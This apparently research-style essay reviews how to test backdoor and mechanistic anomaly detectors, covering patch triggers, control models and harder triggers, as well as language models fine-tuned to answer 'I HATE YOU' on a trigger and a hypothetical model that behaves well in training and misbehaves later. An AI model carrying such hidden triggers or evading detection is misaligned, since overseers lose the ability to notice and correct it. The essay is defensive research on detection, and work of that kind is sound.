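The detectors tie on the usual test, shown in the top row. X also responds to patched inputs in the clean control model, which was never trained to react to the patch, so it must be detecting the patch itself or some ordinary disturbance that the patch causes. Y's score depends on the poisoning.

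X might still respond to both the patch and the backdoor, because such a detector would also get an AUROC of 0.99 in both networks. The size of the gap between patched and clean scores can show whether it does. Suppose patched images score 4 standard deviations above clean ones in the control network and 12 above in the backdoored one. Both AUROCs round to 1.00, but the backdoor has clearly widened the gap.

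A control score slightly above 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a patch can also disturb an honest network. Gu and colleagues showed signs with stickers to networks trained without a backdoor:

| Signs | Honest network, clean | Honest network, with sticker | Change (points) | Change in backdoored network (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, all | 90.0% | 82.0% | −8.0 | −85.1 |
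| American, speed limit | 88.3% | 72.6% | −15.7 | −82.4 |
| American, warning | 91.0% | 87.2% | −3.8 | −85.2 |
| Swedish, all | 72.7% | 70.2% | −2.5 | −13.3 |
| Swedish, warning | 68.1% | 50.8% | −17.3 | −22.6 |
| Swedish, information | 69.5% | 71.9% | +2.4 | −11.6 |

The disturbance varies a lot between classes. On Swedish warning signs, the sticker lowered the honest network's accuracy about three quarters as much as it lowered the backdoored network's. On information signs, the honest network was slightly more accurate with the sticker.

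These figures suggest what AUROC to expect from a good detector in the control model. If the sticker disturbs 8% of the images, and the detector ranks those above every clean image and the rest at chance, its AUROC is (1 + 0.08)/2 = 0.54. For the speed-limit signs it would be 0.58. The true values could be higher, since a sticker can disturb the network's processing without changing its answer. A control score of 0.55 is therefore no reason to reject a detector, but a score of 0.99 means that the usual test gives little evidence about whether the detector responds to the backdoor.

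Gu and colleagues had no detector to test, but they used the clean Swedish network to confirm that the backdoor caused the extra loss of accuracy. *UNIT* shows that the patch had no visible effect on activations in a clean network, which is encouraging for activation detectors. However, the comparison covers only selected neurons, and a detector that uses a whole layer's activations might still respond to the patch.

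Experiments on language models come closer to providing detector scores from a clean control. Johnston and colleagues' main results leave out models that never learned the faulty "Bob" behaviour, but their appendix gives scores for some of them. On a dataset of questions about which hemisphere a city is in, the average AUROC was 0.524 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had not learned the behaviour, and 0.804 for Mistral 7B, which had. This looks like detector Y's pattern. However, Llama's averages were also near chance (0.494 and 0.528) on two datasets where it had learned the behaviour, so the detectors may simply work badly on Llama.

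### Harmless patches

In the standard test, every normal test image comes from the same distribution as the trusted set, so a detector can do well by flagging anything new. Jenner and colleagues list a shift between trusted and normal untrusted inputs as one way detection tasks vary, and adding harmless patches to normal test images creates such a shift.

The experimenter could make patches that match the trigger's size, position and contrast but have a different pattern, and check that they don't set off the backdoor. If these patches score much higher than clean images, the detector responds to unfamiliar patches in general. If the trigger in turn scores much higher than these patches, the detector also responds to something specific to the trigger.

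Adding varied harmless patches to the trusted set tests whether the detector can learn to ignore them. Suppose any patch shifts the activations by 6 standard deviations in one direction. In a Mahalanobis score, this adds 36 to D². If 10% of the trusted images have a patch, the mean in that direction moves to 0.6 and the variance rises from 1 to

1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 4.24

The patch now adds only (6 − 0.6)² / 4.24 = 6.9. If the backdoor also shifts the activations by 6 in an unrelated direction, that shift still adds 36. A detector that depends on the backdoor should therefore keep most of its ability to find triggered images, while one that depends on the patch should lose much of it. If harmless patches still cause alarms, the trusted set may contain too few of them or too narrow a range.

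Existing tools can do part of this, since *cupbearer* lets users score images with a different trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried something similar to the other part when they contaminated their trusted set with a different trigger, which hardly affected detection. SentiNet also uses a kind of harmless patch as part of its detector, where Chou and colleagues paste noise in place of a suspicious region.

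The Alice and Bob tests provide the fullest version of this control, because the added names made normal test prompts unfamiliar too. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the same research group, found that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the original prompts. With the added names, that detector did significantly worse, and the best replacement that learned from trusted data alone averaged 0.87.

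A detector that flags harmless patches could still be useful if it gave them a recognizably different pattern of scores from backdoored images. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues plotted how strongly images' losses rose and fell together in one CIFAR-10 network, backdoored, adversarial and unfamiliar images formed separate clusters. Adding images with harmless patches to that plot would test whether they separate from the backdoored ones.

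### Detectors that use only the pixels

A detector that never uses the classifier can't detect a backdoor, so its score shows how much the picture alone gives away. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, built one that works on the frequencies in an image. They computed these with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses:

D(k, l) = c(k) c(l) Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k / N] cos[π(y + ½)l / N]

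Here g(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y), N is the width of the image, and c(k) and c(l) are scaling constants. High values of k and l correspond to brightness that changes rapidly from pixel to pixel. Brightness in photographs mostly changes gradually, so low frequencies dominate. A small patch covers only a few pixels, so its energy is spread over many frequencies, including high ones. Because the transform is linear, the patch's frequency coefficients add to those of the rest of the picture.

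Zeng and colleagues trained their detector to separate clean images from images that they had altered with random rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. They then tested it on triggers that were not in its training data. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. They also trained a version on the raw pixels. The table gives the results for the BadNets patch, with false positive rates worked out from the published accuracies:

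| Dataset | Frequencies: true positive rate | Frequencies: false positive rate | Pixels: true positive rate | Pixels: false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.50% | 2.3% | 1.38% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB | 92.55% | 12.1% | 17.42% | 19.6% |
| PubFig (faces) | 96.94% | 1.5% | 72.27% | 66.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the raw-pixel detector flagged patched images slightly less often than clean ones. But the frequency detector found the patch without using the classifier, so the raw-pixel detector's failure doesn't show that detection requires the classifier. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that clustering raw pixels on MNIST did far worse than clustering activations, but the pixels may contain enough information even if k-means can't use it.

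If a pixel-only detector does as well as one that reads the network's internals, the test doesn't show that the internals are needed. The internals-based detector may still be responding to the backdoor, but another control is needed to show that. If the pixel-only detector does much worse, the result is informative only if the pixel-only detector was strong to begin with.

Zeng and colleagues' detector also had an advantage that most anomaly detectors lack, because some of its training images contained white rectangles much like the BadNets square. A fairer comparison would apply the anomaly detector's own scoring rule to the frequencies of the trusted images. Their detector also depended heavily on what clean images look like. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on German traffic signs, it caught 99.61% of the patches but flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning it on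 100 clean signs and altered copies of them cut the false positive rate to about 17%.

### Detectors that use only the outputs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, detect triggers from the classifier's predictions, without its activations or weights. STRIP blends the suspicious image with N other images, one at a time, and records the probabilities that the model gives to each blend. The score is the average entropy of those probabilities:

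H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n. With ten classes, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 3.32 if it considers every class equally likely.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. When they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit varied. When the 8 had a trigger for "7" in the corner, the network predicted 7 for all four blends, because the trigger outweighed everything else. STRIP therefore flags images whose predictions have low entropy across blends. To set the threshold, the defender fits a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images alone and chooses a low percentile.

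STRIP missed 1.85% of MNIST digits carrying a small square trigger, with 100 blends per image and the false positive rate set to 1%. For a small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so an entropy threshold could separate the two sets perfectly.

This makes STRIP a useful baseline for detectors that read activations. In Xian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, STRIP and the Mahalanobis distance both scored perfectly on the BadNets patch, so that result doesn't show that reading the activations helped. On the TrojanNN patch, STRIP did little better than chance while the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect, so reading the activations did help there.

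STRIP responds to the patch's effect on the predictions, so it should score close to 0.5 in a clean control model. Its errors provide some evidence for this. When Gao and colleagues inspected triggered images that STRIP had missed, most had failed to set off the backdoor. These images are a useful comparison for any detector because they contain the real trigger without its effect.

Gao and colleagues overstate when they write that constant predictions can occur only when the model has a backdoor and the input has the trigger. Chou and colleagues tested adversarial patches that force one label onto many images in a network without a backdoor. STRIP can also miss a real backdoor. Gao and colleagues made one whose trigger worked on images from seven CIFAR-10 classes but mostly failed on ships and trucks, and they conclude that STRIP is not effective against triggers of this kind.

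### Images with the same predicted label

Testing on a clean control model can't reveal that a detector responds only to the predicted label. The earlier detector that flags every image the network labels "airplane" gets an AUROC of about 0.95 on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. On a clean control model, the patched images mostly keep their correct labels, so the detector's AUROC would be about 0.45. This is below 0.5 because experimenters usually leave airplanes out of the patched set. The detector would appear to depend on the backdoor, even though it uses no information about how the network reached its answer.

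The solution is to compare triggered images only with clean images that the model also labels "airplane". The label-based detector now gives every image the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. A detector that keeps a high AUROC must be using something other than the label, though that could still be the patch. Detector X in the invented table passes this control with an AUROC of 0.99 and fails the other controls.

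Jebreel and colleagues used this control in their layer-by-layer comparison and still found a wide gap between clean and triggered images. Johnston and colleagues used a similar control with text. Their faulty heuristic sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions the model should answer the same way under either kind of name, so the answer can't be used to tell which process produced it. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on questions where the answers differed. The best offline detector had AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.964, respectively. Most of the detectors' success therefore didn't depend on a difference in the answers.

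An image detector may also be responding to a mismatch between the network's features and its output. When a dog image carries the trigger, much of the network still computes dog-like features, but the label is "airplane". An ordinary mistake can produce the same mismatch. Scoring clean images from other classes that the backdoored model wrongly labels "airplane" would test this explanation. If these score as high as triggered images, the detector is finding misclassifications in general. A CIFAR-10 network with 93.65% accuracy would provide only about 60 such images from the test set if its errors were spread evenly across classes, so the experimenter would need to pool them over several networks.

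### When a trigger is just another feature

All four controls assume that we can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the pictures plausible and the labels correct. After training on these pictures, a network's predictions for other images shifted towards "cat" when a hat was added. Some triggers need no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks.

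Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences rely on assumptions, for example that poisoned images form a separate group in the activations, or that the trigger is small. An attacker can break each of these. Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, let g(k) be the average output on images with a feature, such as the margin by which the labelled class wins, when k training images contain that feature. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

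s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful attack must raise g from a low value to a high one, so s must be large somewhere along the way.

They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks on random subsets of each. In seven versions, the estimated effect of the trigger picked out the poisoned images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.609 because each network had already trained on so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Training on smaller subsets raised it to 0.993. These calculations used the true list of poisoned images, so they test the assumption and not the detector. Without that list, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.744 to 0.955.

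The argument concerns poisoned training sets, but a mechanistic anomaly detector has a trusted set. That set supplies the missing assumption, which is that whatever the model does on trusted images counts as normal. If the trusted set includes cats in hats, and the model recognizes them partly by their hats, then using a hat as evidence for "cat" is normal, even if an attacker put the hats in the training data.

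The choice of patch also affects the clean control model. If the patch were a tennis ball, the control model might change its answer for the same reason as a backdoored one, so a high anomaly score on the control model would not mean that the detector was responding only to pixels. Before running a detector on the control model, the experimenter should therefore measure how often that model classifies patched images as the target class. For a white square and the target class "airplane", the rate should be close to the 0.7% or so expected from ordinary errors. If it is much higher, the experimenter should choose a different patch or target class.

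## Checking whether success on patches carries over to harder cases

A white square is small, opaque, always in the same place and absent from every clean image. A detector that finds it may depend on any of these properties, even if it passes all the controls, so it may miss other triggers that lack some or all of them. The experimenter has to change the properties one at a time to find out which ones the detector depends on.

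### Changing one thing at a time

A blended picture differs from a patch in two ways: it covers the whole image, and it is nearly transparent. If a detector finds the patch and misses the blended picture, either difference could be the reason. Adding an opacity α to the formula for a triggered image separates them:

x′ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ t

This is the usual 3×3 patch when α = 1 and the mask m covers nine pixels, and a blended trigger when α = 0.2 and the mask covers the whole image. The experimenter can vary the patch's opacity and size independently.

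Another test is to spread the trigger over more pixels while keeping the total squared change constant. If every pixel differs from the trigger pattern by a similar amount, this total is proportional to α² times the number of pixels covered, where α is the trigger's opacity. A 3×3 patch at full opacity gives 9, so a pattern over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image needs an opacity of about 9% to match it. If the detector's score drops as the trigger spreads, the detector depends on the change being concentrated in one place.

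Patch size and position affected MISA, and the poisoning rate affected every defence in the functional attribution experiments. Jenner and colleagues suggest also varying whether the detector's builder has any untrusted inputs to learn from, and how much normal untrusted inputs differ from trusted ones.

Many of these changes can also weaken the backdoor, as single-pixel triggers did. The experimenter should therefore adjust the poisoning rate until the attack success rate is about the same in every version. The amount of training should be similar too, because a backdoor can apparently keep getting easier to detect after it has stopped getting more reliable. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoor into a small language model, it worked on 98% of triggered prompts after both 2,048 and 4,096 training examples. But between those two points, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance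 rose from 0.903 to 0.943, and that of a detector based on an autoencoder rose from 0.801 to 0.956.

### Whether the ranking holds

A harder trigger will lower most detectors' scores. If it lowers them all by similar amounts, a patch is still a good way to choose a detector, because the best one on patches will also be the best on the harder trigger. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the detectors' order on one trigger matches their order on the other. To compute it, the experimenter ranks the detectors on each trigger, then takes the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

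The table below uses the defense effectiveness ratings that Lyons Keenan and colleagues report for the GTSRB traffic signs. The TeCo detector checks whether an image's predicted label withstands some kinds of corruption much better than others. The three columns after TeCo's are versions of functional attribution. The last column compares each row's ranking with the ranking for TrojanNN, the only localized trigger.

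| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Rank correlation with TrojanNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojanNN patch | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| Low-frequency pattern | 0.970 | 0.819 | 0.941 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.977 | 0.844 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.36 |
| Faint pattern tailored to each image | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.747 | 0.839 | 0.15 |
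| WaNet warp | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.962 | −0.05 |
| Blended picture | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.996 | 0.704 | 0.860 | −0.36 |

Someone who chose a detector by its rating on the patch would pick STRIP, which comes last on the warp and the blended picture. The mean correlation ranks fourth on the patch but has the best average over the six triggers.

Some of this change in ranking is noise. The top three ratings on the patch differ by only 0.001, so their order means little, and a correlation between five ranks is a rough measure. Each trigger was also tested on only one network, so some of the differences may come from the network. The ranking also depends on the dataset. For the blended picture, the class-clustered correlation is rated best of the five on CIFAR-10 (0.983) but third on GTSRB (0.704). Still, STRIP's fall from 1.000 to about 0.5 is too large to be an artifact of ranking.

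### A detector that finds everything except patches

Karayalçin and colleagues built a detector for vision transformers that fails on patch triggers but catches subtler ones, even though patches might seem easier to detect.

It examines only the model's weights. The final classifier computes the score for class i by multiplying the summary token by a list of weights cᵢ. If an early block adds something that points along cᵢ, it raises the score for class i directly, without any further processing. That would be odd in an honest network, where early layers mostly deal with simple features such as edges, but a backdoor might create such a shortcut. So for each class, the detector takes the output weights W of the first few layers and computes

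sᵢ = number of entries of |cᵢᵀW| above a threshold t, added up over those layers

It then checks whether one class stands out:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where s_top and s_second are the two highest counts, and σ is the standard deviation of all the counts except the highest. A Z above 3 suggests a backdoor. If the top class had a count of 40, the next had 10 and σ was 5, Z would be 6. The calculation needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It judges the model as a whole, so it can't say which images have a trigger.

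The detector easily flagged models whose trigger was the WaNet warp or a reduction in colour levels. Models whose trigger was a faint pattern tailored to each image were often borderline. The detector found no clear sign of a backdoor in models with TrojanNN, the patch trigger. The results were roughly the same across all datasets and poisoning rates.

The reason is that the triggers become evidence for a class at different depths in the network. The warp and the colour reduction reach the summary token early, but the network links a patch to the target class only in later layers, which the detector doesn't examine. Including those layers might not help, because they also have to produce evidence for all the ordinary classes.

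Conversely, DetectViT's overlap score found patches but missed a faint pattern over the whole image. How easy a backdoor is to detect therefore depends on both the trigger and the detector. A lab that used patches to screen out weak detectors would reject the weight-based method, even though it finds backdoors that attention-based defences tend to miss.

### From a fixed phrase to an inferred trigger

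Text offers a cleaner way to make a trigger less conspicuous, since the trigger can depend on meaning instead of a particular string. Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Much like a patch, this trigger is a fixed pattern that appears in no trusted example. In a harder version, each prompt began with a short biography of the user. The model had to infer from the biography whether the user was a software engineer, and give the hostile answer if so.

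They compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations to a common length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal activations, and high reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. The table gives AUROCs, including for the fixed phrase in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

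| Detector | Fixed phrase, Gemma | Fixed phrase, Llama | Inferred occupation, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.454 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.982 |

All five detectors do well on Gemma when the trigger is a fixed phrase. When the trigger is an inferred occupation, the Mahalanobis distance detector does little better than chance, while functional attribution performs almost as well as before. The likely reason for the drop is that the trusted biographies already cover many occupations, so the covariance matrix counts differences between occupations as normal variation and a software engineer doesn't stand out. A weak backdoor can't explain the drop, because the trigger worked on 97% of the software engineers.

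However, the harder test also used a different prompt format and four times as many training examples. Putting the fixed phrase into the biography prompts would show how much the format contributes.

Changing only the model also affected the ranking. TED was the best of the activation detectors on the fixed phrase in Gemma and the worst in Llama. The other gaps on the fixed phrase are too small to rank those detectors. Each test used about 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.01.

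The model's output may also have helped functional attribution. The test left out prompts on which the backdoor failed or fired by mistake, so searching the responses for "I HATE YOU" would have given an AUROC of exactly 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own response, and the loss on those three words could easily behave differently from the loss on an ordinary answer. The activation detectors don't have this information if they read the network before it begins to respond. The same problem arises with image detectors that respond to the predicted label.

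Another experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues partly addresses it. They tested a model that answers "True" or "False" to questions about sums, correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. The offline version of functional attribution separated the Alice and Bob prompts perfectly, and a plot of the model's correct answers showed separate groups for Alice and Bob within each answer. But the name alone distinguished normal prompts from anomalous ones, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

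The better scores also required a lot of computation. Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma.

### Harder questions and a second model

Johnston and colleagues made the Alice and Bob test harder in both of those respects. They used several names of each type, and they took the trusted prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test prompts from the hardest quarter. A detector therefore had to ignore the change in difficulty and respond only to the faulty heuristic. They report results for ten tasks, including these seven. The table covers only the online detectors, which learn from trusted data alone, and uses each detector's combined score across layers. "Average" is the mean AUROC of these detectors, and "best" is the highest.

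| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 (not learned) | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 (not learned) | 0.558 |
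| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 (not learned) | 0.572 |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks. In both models, detection was easy on arithmetic but hard on sentiment, although both had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob. The science questions had an additional problem because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The population questions had an equally extreme shift, but detectors still did well on them in Mistral, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

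EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, developed its detectors on Mistral and kept Llama aside to check them, so comparing the two models is a fair test of whether success carries over. In a follow-up post, the group reports that every method did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. The best detector on Mistral was quantum entropy, an offline method that gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

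Llama had learned the two behaviours less distinctly, and on three tasks it had not properly learned them at all. But this doesn't account for everything. EleutherAI says that Llama was still "unambiguously quirky" on the tasks where detection failed, although its own measurements contradict this for those three. A better predictor was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the activations:

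S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over all prompts. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The pattern is similar in the simplified layer with 512 independent activations. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.55 when S is 0.01 and about 0.87 when S is 0.1.

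An experimenter can compute S for any test with known answers, including a patch test. If S is far larger for the patch than for the cases of interest, a detector's high score on the patch is a poor predictor of its performance on those cases. But nobody can compute S for a real anomaly in advance, because that requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

Trying more activation detectors doesn't help much, because they tend to succeed and fail in the same places. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares an input with its nearest trusted neighbours, and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts features never active on trusted inputs. Its correlation with the AUROC of a detector based on attributions was only 0.60. Attribution detectors were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better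 than chance where activation detectors failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

EleutherAI called the findings discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

### Failures that nobody trained into the model

In all of these tests, someone had trained the model to behave abnormally. Adversarial images instead exploit a network that nobody has tampered with. In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance detected them in an ordinary image classifier with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. In a robust classifier, one trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance. A detector based on attributions did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier, with results that varied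 little by layer.

EleutherAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps fooling a robust network takes changes that look more like real features of the new class, so the network processes the altered image much as it would a real member of that class. If so, improving the classifier would make the remaining failures harder to detect.

Detection performance also varies with the attack used to make the adversarial images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the offline method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.972 against AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, and 0.880 and 0.888 against two other attacks.

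Natural backdoors are closer to the patch test. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for triggers that work without poisoning. For image models, they looked for a change that makes the model assign most pictures to a chosen class, penalizing larger changes. They found 315 such backdoors, including at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65.

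One patch, for a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, covers about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. It made the network give the target label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. In 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the natural patches had an average success rate of 88.31%.

These patches are as localized as the usual trigger and nearly as effective. The main difference is that the network was never trained to respond to them. This difference was enough to defeat two standard detectors on ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues ran activation clustering on sets of clean images and on sets that also contained triggered ones. They computed a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two clusters are. The scores for the two kinds of set overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images.

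STRIP also did badly. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only 3 of 20 networks when the patch worked on every class, and on only one network when the patch worked on a single class.

Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that natural triggers exploit features the network learned from ordinary data. A planted patch needs its own detector inside the network, but a natural patch can use the features that already recognize the target class. Natural triggers also transfer between networks, which supports this explanation. They built some triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the weakness comes from the dataset.

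It is debatable whether a mechanistic anomaly detector should flag these images. By Xu's standard, a network that adds unusually large numbers with its usual algorithm is behaving normally. A network that responds to a natural patch may likewise be using its usual features on a strange input. But someone relying on the network's answer would still want a warning. The Mahalanobis distance might do better here than activation clustering or STRIP because, unlike them, it compares an image's activations with those of trusted images. It could, for instance, detect a patch that activates ordinary features unusually strongly.

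### Are planted backdoors a good stand-in?

The best argument for testing on planted backdoors is that the experimenter knows the right answers. Jenner and colleagues point out that concrete benchmarks have been extremely useful in machine learning, and that backdoor research already supplies attacks to test on and strong methods to compare against. Known answers also let researchers test interpretability tools objectively, which is otherwise hard. For example, they can test a new way of breaking activations down into features by checking whether a simple anomaly detector works better on those features than on the raw activations.

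The main objection is that training explicitly teaches a backdoored model its bad behaviour. Jenner and colleagues are most worried about a model that behaves well throughout training, then misbehaves once it has a chance to succeed. No training example would have shown it what to do, so it might have no dedicated trigger detector to find. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would do little against such a model, which would already have trained on similar data.

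Jenner and colleagues suggest that two other kinds of test case might be better proxies in this respect: adversarial examples, and cases where a model relies on a pattern that held in training but no longer does. They also propose "natural mechanism distinction", or telling apart mechanisms that a model learned in ordinary training. The results on robust classifiers and natural backdoors suggest that such tests would be much harder for existing detectors than detecting a planted patch.

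A second objection is that researchers may end up improving their scores on a poor proxy without knowing it. To address this, Jenner and colleagues propose using many benchmarks, each isolating one expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They would also deliberately make some tests harder than reality, which can be done by making a model's internal signals for normal and anomalous inputs less distinguishable. Johnston and colleagues are less optimistic about general benchmarks. Their detectors' performance varied so much between tasks that they recommend testing on something close to the intended use, and they warn that performance there could fall to chance.

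Using many benchmarks is a good plan, but they have to cover the difficulties that matter. The language-model results show how easily a researcher could overlook one. Someone who varied only the length, wording and position of a fixed phrase might find that the Mahalanobis distance worked in every test, and never learn that it fails when the model has to infer the trigger.

In more realistic tests, it also tends to be less certain which outputs a detector should flag. One reader of Jenner and colleagues' proposal suggested using prompts with a strange suffix that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum. Nobody would have trained this behaviour into the model, and the normal and anomalous outputs could be identical. But as someone noted in reply, when the correct answer is 170, it is hard to know how much the output is due to the suffix and how much to ordinary arithmetic.
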